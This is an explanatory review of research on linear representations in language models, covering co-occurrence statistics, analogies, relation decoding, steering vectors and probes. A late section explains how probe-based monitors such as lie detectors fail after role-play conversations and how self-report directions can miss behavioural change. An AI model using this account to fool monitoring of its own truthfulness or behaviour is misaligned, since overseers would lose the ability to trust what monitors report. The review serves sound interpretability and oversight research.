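Years have a first and a last value, so their waves don't complete a whole number of cycles. The first two components trace an open curve, and the later ones add ripples. Both Wikipedia embeddings and activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B fit this pattern for the years 1700 to 2020. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that those years break the symmetry. In Gemma, 1735 and 1835 have unusually similar activations because each digit is a separate token.

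For places, the researchers assumed that how often two US states occur together depends only on the distance between their centres. The leading components should then vary slowly across the map, and they did in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. This evidence is weaker because the researchers compared the maps by eye. They also left out Gemma's first component, which mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York.

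The theory also explains why linear probes can read years and coordinates from curved representations. A probe can add up waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. With the first r components, the share of the variation that the best probe misses is at most

(6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

where D is the number of coordinates and V is 2 for one coordinate and π for two. This holds for many evenly spaced points on a scale that wraps around, if slower waves have larger eigenvalues. For a single coordinate such as a date, 10 components bring the limit down to 14%, but a position on a map needs about 85. For the years 1900 to 2020 in Wikipedia embeddings, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on other years shot up when the number of components reached the number of training years, 60, because the probe could then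 fit those years exactly.

### Deleting the evidence about months

If the circle comes from how often months occur together, deleting those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, as if months occurred near one another only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", whose other meaning distorts its vector.)

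Other words still carry information about the order of the months. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". The researchers still recovered the order from a table of only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again without the month pairs. They did not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

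Their explanation is that the time of year affects many words at once. Suppose each word is most common in one season and, within any season, words occur independently. How often two words occur together then depends only on how far apart their seasons are. The eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries in the table. The embeddings must have a limited number of dimensions, because with enough to reproduce the whole table, they would reproduce the zeros too.

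This is causal evidence about word embeddings, since the researchers changed the statistics and observed the effect. But they edited the table of statistics rather than the text, and they did not retrain a language model.

### Why some attributes get one direction

The same approach explains analogies such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, assume that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, and that each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes.

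For example, let the factor for gender be 1.5 if two words match and 0.5 if they don't, and the factor for royalty be 1.8 or 0.2. "King" and "queen" then occur together 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times as often as they would by chance, and "king" and "woman" only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 times as often. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, with one term for gender and one for royalty. Each term contributes exactly one direction. The resulting vectors are as follows, leaving out a coordinate that all four words share.

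| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Royal | king (0.74, 1.05) | queen (−0.74, 1.05) |
| Not royal | man (0.74, −1.05) | woman (−0.74, −1.05) |

The four points form a rectangle, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is exactly "queen". Without the logarithm, the table also contains a term for the product of gender and royalty. That term adds a coordinate, which is 0.63 for "king" and "woman" and −0.63 for "queen" and "man". On that coordinate, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is 1.90, while "queen" is −0.63.

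Wikipedia embeddings built from the logarithms of the ratios solved more of the standard analogies than embeddings built from the ratios themselves. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers set the entries for the pairs in an analogy to zero. In an earlier experiment that they cite, the analogies still held even with those pairs removed from the training text.

*Analogies Explained* (2019) proved, with explicit error terms, that analogies are linear in embeddings that factorize pointwise mutual information. The result depends on whether one word can paraphrase a combination of others. Korchinski and colleagues add that a yes-or-no attribute needs only one dimension if it affects the surrounding words independently of other attributes.

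Real attributes are often not independent, and words like "bank" have several meanings. This may partly explain why embeddings do so badly on relations such as "player" and "team", since replacing a player with a team probably doesn't change the surrounding words in the same way for every sport.

### Where hierarchies come from

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, extends the theory to categories. In Wikipedia, words that are closer in WordNet's tree of categories tend to occur together more often. The average entry in the co-occurrence table falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the tree.

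One of their examples is a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". The curve they fitted gives a table whose entry for two words s steps apart is 1.967 × e^(−1.235s). The table's largest eigenvalue is 3.47, for a pattern with the same sign on all seven words. The next is 2.71, for a pattern that separates plants from animals. The next two are both 1.80, for the patterns that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions come before finer ones in any full binary tree if similarity falls with distance.

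Unlike the weekdays, the tree has no small subspace that dominates. The eigenvalues sum to 13.77, so the division between plants and animals accounts for only about a fifth of that sum.

The researchers tested the theory on many 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading directions in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B's output vectors matched its predictions much better than with shuffled words. The theory also approximately reproduces the right angles that Park and colleagues found between a category's vector and the difference between that vector and a subcategory's.

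Nava and Wyart conclude that this arrangement may be useful to a model but does not arise for that reason. Their results show that word counts are enough to produce it in word embeddings, but don't rule out that usefulness also contributes to it in language models. They also left ambiguous words out of their tests and did not examine activations, which depend on context.

### Why some relations are linear and others are not

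Statistics might also explain why a model represents some facts linearly and others not. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They approximated everything the model does between the subject and the answer by

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the middle-layer activation at the end of the subject's name, and o is the final activation, which is used to predict the answer. The matrix W is the average derivative of o with respect to s over eight examples of the relation, b is a constant vector, and β corrects the scale.

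They tested the formula's faithfulness, which is how often it predicts the same word as the model. They also tested its causality, which is how often a change to s, computed by inverting W, makes the model give another chosen answer, such as "guitar". In GPT-J, the formula was faithful for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named 69 of the executives.

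W can use many dimensions of the subject's representation, so a linear relation in this sense is not a single direction. Adding one constant vector to s, as in the "king" and "queen" analogy, worked much less well. The formula also worked poorly when applied to the subject's initial embedding, so it depends on information that the early layers add.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether word frequencies predict which relations are linear. For about two dozen factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its answer occurred together in the training text. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with its causality score, the measure of linearity, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for answers alone. Lee and colleagues list the study as the only empirical analysis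 in their survey of when the linear representation hypothesis holds.

The relations became almost perfectly linear, with an average causality above 0.9, once the average count passed a threshold.

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training were already linear then, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the stage of training. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell, and GPT-J was trained on different data.

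A model can know a fact without representing it linearly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation with frequency was weaker, at 0.42. Counting pairs of words may poorly measure how often a text expresses that kind of knowledge.

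These are correlations, and frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, models answer questions about frequent facts more accurately. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that a causal claim would require training models on altered data, which they could not afford. A direct test would be to add many mentions of stars and their constellations to the training text, keep everything else the same, and check whether the relation becomes linear.

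*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with how often the subject and answer occurred together, and 0.57 with the frequency of the answer alone. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the two studies used different scores, counts and types of correlation.

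Another measure predicted faithfulness better, with a correlation of 0.74. The researchers estimated the model's likely outputs for a subject followed by the neutral prompt "is known for", and checked how highly its answer to the real question ranked among them. They suggest that a relation is linear when the answer is salient, meaning that the subject makes it likely whatever the question. Salience and frequency may be compatible explanations, because an answer could become salient by occurring often with the subject.

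An experiment on the formula's parts supports the idea that much of the information belongs to the subject. The formula for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. When the researchers replaced its matrix W with the one for largest cities but kept the constant b, it still gave 12 right answers. With b alone, it gave no right answers. The constant therefore seems to select the relation, while the matrix seems to carry information about the country that is useful for both relations.

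Salience was a weaker predictor in some other models, with a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-J. In Qwen3 8B, a simpler method that applies the output vectors directly to the subject's activation did better, at 0.79 compared with 0.66. The test also checks only the first token of an answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about where they studied began with "University", so a match there is weak evidence that the formula found the right institution.

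### What word counts leave out

A table of word-pair counts gives each word the same vector in every sentence, but a language model's vector for a word can change with context. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own stays off the circle formed by the other months through every layer. After "The month of the year is", it moves towards its place on the circle over successive layers. Word-pair counts can explain why the months form a circle, but not how the model identifies this "May" as a month.

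Context seems to matter for places too, since averaged word vectors predicted coordinates much less well than Llama-2-7B's activations did in Barenholtz's control experiment. Many other features, such as whether a statement is true or how many characters a line already contains, belong to a whole passage and not to any word in it. A similar theory might still apply to them, because a language model's last layer approximately factorizes a larger table, with contexts as rows and possible next words as columns. But long contexts almost never repeat, so nobody can fill in that table by counting. The model has to compute which contexts are alike, and statistics about pairs of words don't explain how it does so.

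## Whether models process directions linearly

The statistics of text may explain why a model represents a feature as a direction, but they don't determine what later layers do with it. A linear probe can read a feature perfectly even if later layers respond to it in a complicated way, but the effect of steering depends on that response.

Let F(h) be the final activation that the later layers compute from a middle-layer activation h. If those layers processed a direction v linearly, adding α times v would give

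F(h + αv) = F(h) + αu

with the same vector u for every size α and every text. Doubling the change would double its effect, the effects of two directions would add up, and the context would make no difference. For a very small α, calculus guarantees roughly this for any smooth network, except that u can differ from text to text. The dispute is about whether it holds across texts, and at sizes large enough to change what a model does.

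Some non-linearity comes from the architecture, because transformers rescale activations to a standard length before most layers read them. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to v, which has length 1. Adding 5v, 10v, 20v or 40v gives it a cosine with v of 0.45, 0.71, 0.89 or 0.97, respectively. Adding eight times as much of v therefore only about doubles the reading of v after rescaling. At 40v, the readings of features perpendicular to v fall to about a quarter of their original values. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* finds that steering methods differ mainly in how they combine changes to the activation's angle and length. The non-linearity from rescaling is mild, since adding more of v always increases the reading of v.

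### Evidence for simple processing

Several results fit the idea that later layers treat directions fairly simply. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If each layer transformed directions in complicated ways, the same vector would probably mean something else a few layers later.

Training can also leave behind a vector that changes a model's output when added to its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text, before and after further training on a narrow topic. Adding the difference to the activations while the model ran produced text similar to the new training data.

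The rotations that carry facts between models are weaker evidence. Cheng and colleagues chained rotations from one model to a second and then a third, and kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of a direct rotation. A rotated activation from another model also recovered 18% of the facts that the receiving model stored but failed to recall. Later layers can therefore use a linearly transformed activation from a different model, but they may still process it non-linearly.

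In a recent case, the best amount of steering depended on the context. The language model GPT-6 Astra had edited the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and made it better at mathematics without training it. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit amounts to steering of roughly the form

h ← h + (s · h)v

where v is a fixed direction related to the model's habit of repeating itself, and s determines how far to push. Training s improved the results further. A single direction was enough here, but a single strength was not the best choice.

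### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt trained steering vectors as counterexamples to both of the claims that Olah had distinguished, that scaling a direction changes a feature's intensity and that adding directions composes features. The first experiment uses one direction at four sizes. At each size, the vector steers a common language model towards a different task and not towards the other three. One task is to write responses that another language model judges negative in sentiment. Hewitt chose negative sentiment because the steered model's responses are slightly positive without steering.

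The second experiment uses two vectors. Each steers for its own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

Hewitt found the vectors by using gradient descent to make example responses more probable, with a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and researchers usually penalize it to keep a vector from disrupting the rest of the model's output.

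A few neurons can produce the second result. Let x and y be the amounts of the two vectors, and let each neuron output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of x and y.

| Neuron | First vector alone | Second vector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − y), promotes task 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, y − x), promotes task 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, x + y − 1), promotes task 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three neurons can also make a network respond only to sizes within a limited range. The sum max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3) is 1 when x is 2, and 0 when x is at most 1 or at least 3.

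Competition between possible responses could produce something similar without any such neurons. Suppose three responses have the linear scores 20x, 20y and 15x + 15y, where x and y are the amounts of the two vectors added. Adding only the first vector gives scores of 20, 0 and 15, so the first response gets over 99% of the probability. Adding both gives 20, 20 and 30, so the third response gets over 99%. Each vector alone raises the third response's score, but raises another response's score more. The word "friend" overtook "mother" in the same way in the earlier example of steering at the last layer.

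This explanation is less plausible for properties that a single response can have at the same time. Hewitt interprets the results as evidence of highly non-linear processing. A cleaner test would measure the log-odds of one fixed response against another as the vector grows. If processing is linear, the log-odds will follow a straight line, so a reversal would rule out linearity. Whichever explanation is right, the effect of at least some vectors at one size does not reliably predict their effect at another.

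### Whether optimised vectors are natural

Gradient descent adjusted thousands of coordinates to produce exactly this behaviour, so the resulting vectors might have little to do with the features a model uses when nobody intervenes. A difference of means at least comes from activations that the model produced on real text.

Hewitt anticipates and rejects this objection. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and Hewitt sees no reason to consider it, or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, more natural than an optimised vector. Optimised vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that some formal definition of naturalness may exclude these counterexamples, but invites anyone who cares about the distinction to provide one and show that it does.

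There are also arguments in favor of difference of means. Hewitt discusses an essay by Africa (2026) that offers intuitions for why such vectors should work, partly because they are in some sense natural, and grants that these intuitions have some merit. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a theoretical argument that the mean of the differences is the optimal steering vector. The mean is also the vector with the smallest average squared distance to the individual differences. But a vector can be close to the differences and still steer badly if later layers respond to it non-linearly.

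Some optimised vectors are more than useless quirks. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan optimised vectors on a single training example and found that they generalised to other inputs. A vector that exploited a quirk of that example would probably have failed on other inputs.

However, successful steering doesn't show which direction the model itself uses. In 2024 the pseudonymous researcher jacob g w found several steering vectors that were perpendicular to one another but produced very similar behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the problem is general, because many different interventions at the same layer have indistinguishable effects. For example, if a direction has no effect on later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector doesn't change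 the vector's effect.

This weakens Hewitt's argument as evidence about features. A vector that makes responses negative at one size may not be the model's direction for negative sentiment, so a different effect at another size doesn't show that the sentiment direction changes meaning. But this point equally weakens any claim that a difference of means is the model's own direction because it steers the model's responses.

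The experiments establish that vectors with these properties exist in ordinary language models. They don't show how common such vectors are, or whether the directions that a model itself writes behave the same way. Researchers could test this by adding directions they had not optimised for the purpose, such as neurons' output vectors, at many sizes and counting how often the behaviour switches. Existing results on less contrived directions show milder effects, such as the uneven sensitivity around the circle of weekdays and the sudden jumps in the population a model gives for Zittau.

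Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The objection is to treating linearity as reliable enough to build safety methods on.

### A network that stores position as size

The recurrent network mentioned earlier, which encoded position in concentric shells, learned on its own to distinguish features by size. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), small recurrent networks that keep a single running vector. The networks had to read up to nine tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order.

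The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it occurred and used the length of the vector to mark its position. A small example shows how this works. Let the token a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 1), and let the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence b, a, a becomes

1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (0.11, 1)

The largest part is b, so the network outputs b first. It then subtracts b, leaving (0.11, 0), outputs a, and continues. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

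No linear probe can read the second token from this code. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so the first one contains all the information. It is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11 when the second token is a, and 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 when it is b. No threshold separates these groups, because the second token determines only the tenths digit. But adding (−0.1, 0.1) changes the second token from a to b whatever the other tokens are. The code therefore fits composition as addition. It does not fit intensity as scaling, because a smaller vector means a later position, not a weaker feature.

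To test whether real networks use this code, the researchers learned a vector for each token and a size for each position, then used these to edit the running vector. They compared this with patching separate linear subspaces, one for each position or one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after each type of edit.

| Dimensions of the running vector | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Position as size |
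|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the 64-dimensional network, removing the dependence on position cut the success rate from 87% to 21%. Linear probes and ordinary non-linear probes failed to decode the network's whole sequence at once, while a probe that removed one token at a time was almost always correct.

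The method in the last column also works on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sizes can imitate what those networks do because the networks also store tokens one after another. The method's success is therefore evidence for the onion code only when the linear methods fail, a combination that occurs only in the two smallest networks.

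The onion code suited those networks partly because it needs only 30 directions. Giving each combination of 30 tokens and nine positions its own direction would take 270, which is a lot to keep apart in 64 dimensions. The code also suited the task, because the network always needed the tokens in order and received each output as its next input. Networks of the same size without this feedback learned linear codes.

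Language models differ on most of these points. Attention gives a transformer access to each earlier token, so it doesn't have to store a whole sequence in one vector and reproduce it in order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onion codes can't serve as general storage and that they didn't look for these codes in transformers. They also argue that a language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, which might create similar pressure. That is a reason to look for onion codes in language models, but the experiment refutes only the claim that all neural networks represent every feature as a direction.

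### Steering vectors that fail on some inputs

Ordinary steering vectors often fail. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested difference-of-means vectors on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. For a sizeable share of inputs, the vector moved the answer opposite to the intended direction. Some of this came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, so much of the problem seems to come from the behaviour or the dataset rather than the particular model.

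Braun found two signs of reliable steering that can help predict these failures. The first is agreement between the individual difference vectors, measured by their average cosine similarity with the steering vector. The second is good separation between the activations for the two kinds of answer, measured by the distance between the two groups along the steering direction, relative to their spread.

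These measures make sense even if later layers are perfectly linear. Suppose three-quarters of the questions have the difference (1, 0) and the rest have (−0.5, 0.87). The average is about (0.63, 0.22), and its cosine with the second kind of difference is −0.19, so steering with the average moves activations on those questions slightly the wrong way. Unreliable steering can therefore mean that a behaviour has several directions, so it is only weak evidence of non-linear processing.

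Braun lists other possible causes. A large vector may push activations outside the region that later layers received in training, or change overlapping features. The right vector size may vary between inputs, and the arrangement of activations may change with the context. Neither measure distinguishes between these causes.

Braun also made vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions, but they performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

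Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on written summaries and found that it effectively controlled properties such as topic, sentiment and readability. Steering can therefore work on some tasks even though it is unreliable on personality questions.

### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction can also stop matching its label as the context grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with either answer already filled in, then trained a linear probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was factual. Their measure is

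margin = sum over questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

A negative margin means that the probe ranks wrong answers above right ones.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, possibly because the probe had learned which answer the model should give rather than which answer is true. They therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data to find a direction that works in both settings.

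Even this direction failed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two prewritten conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and the other a role play about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The share of questions the model answered correctly also changed.

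| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. In one extra exchange, the user asked for a review of the chakras conversation and the model criticised its own answers. This moved the margin most of the way back from its low point but did not make it positive again. The reversals also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter version.

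The probe's direction was fixed and the statements' positions along it changed, so it isn't clear that any direction moved. The model may use the same direction throughout for something like "true according to the character I am playing", which usually coincides with the truth. If so, the representation is still linear, and only the label "factual" is wrong. By contrast, further training changed the reasoning direction that Nabi studied.

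The steering results are better evidence about processing. The researchers fitted another direction, just before the answer, that biases the model towards "Yes". Adding this vector worked as intended on questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but after the chakras conversation it biased the model towards "No". A network could produce this reversal by multiplying the feature by another that depends on context, much as the colour of an Othello stone depends on whose turn it is. But the vector kept its usual effect in the consciousness conversation, and two conversations are too few to say how common reversals are.

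### Monitors and steering built on one direction

A monitor that reads one direction has the same problems. After the chakras conversation, a lie detector based on the factuality direction would tend to do worse than guessing on claims about chakras, passing false ones and flagging true ones. This failure happens in the kind of conversation where a monitor matters most. Testing on general questions would not reveal it, because the probe still worked on those. Lampinen and colleagues also tried finding the direction without labels, but after long conversations that method often did worse than chance even on general facts.

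The choice of examples also matters. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the same steering while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. Across four open models and nine ways of finding vectors, the directions that changed what a model reported were largely separate from those that changed what it did. A monitor fitted to a model's self-descriptions could therefore miss a change in its behaviour.

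Developers can reduce these risks by testing a probe on long conversations and role plays about the topics they care about, and by refitting it whenever they train the model further. Reading several directions may help if a feature has more than one, but it won't help if the model's whole assessment of a statement changes with the role it is playing.

Steering needs broader tests because it changes the computation instead of only observing it. Hewitt's vectors show that a vector tested at one strength may behave differently at another, and that two vectors that are safe separately may not be safe together. An average effect can also hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* recommends measuring side effects too, for example with small versions of standard benchmarks and a check of how well the steered model predicts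 high-quality text.

Braun's two measures are a quick first check because they need only the activations used to build the vector. Low agreement is a reason to reject a vector before using it, but high agreement is less informative because the measures describe the training examples, not the conversations where someone will later use the vector.
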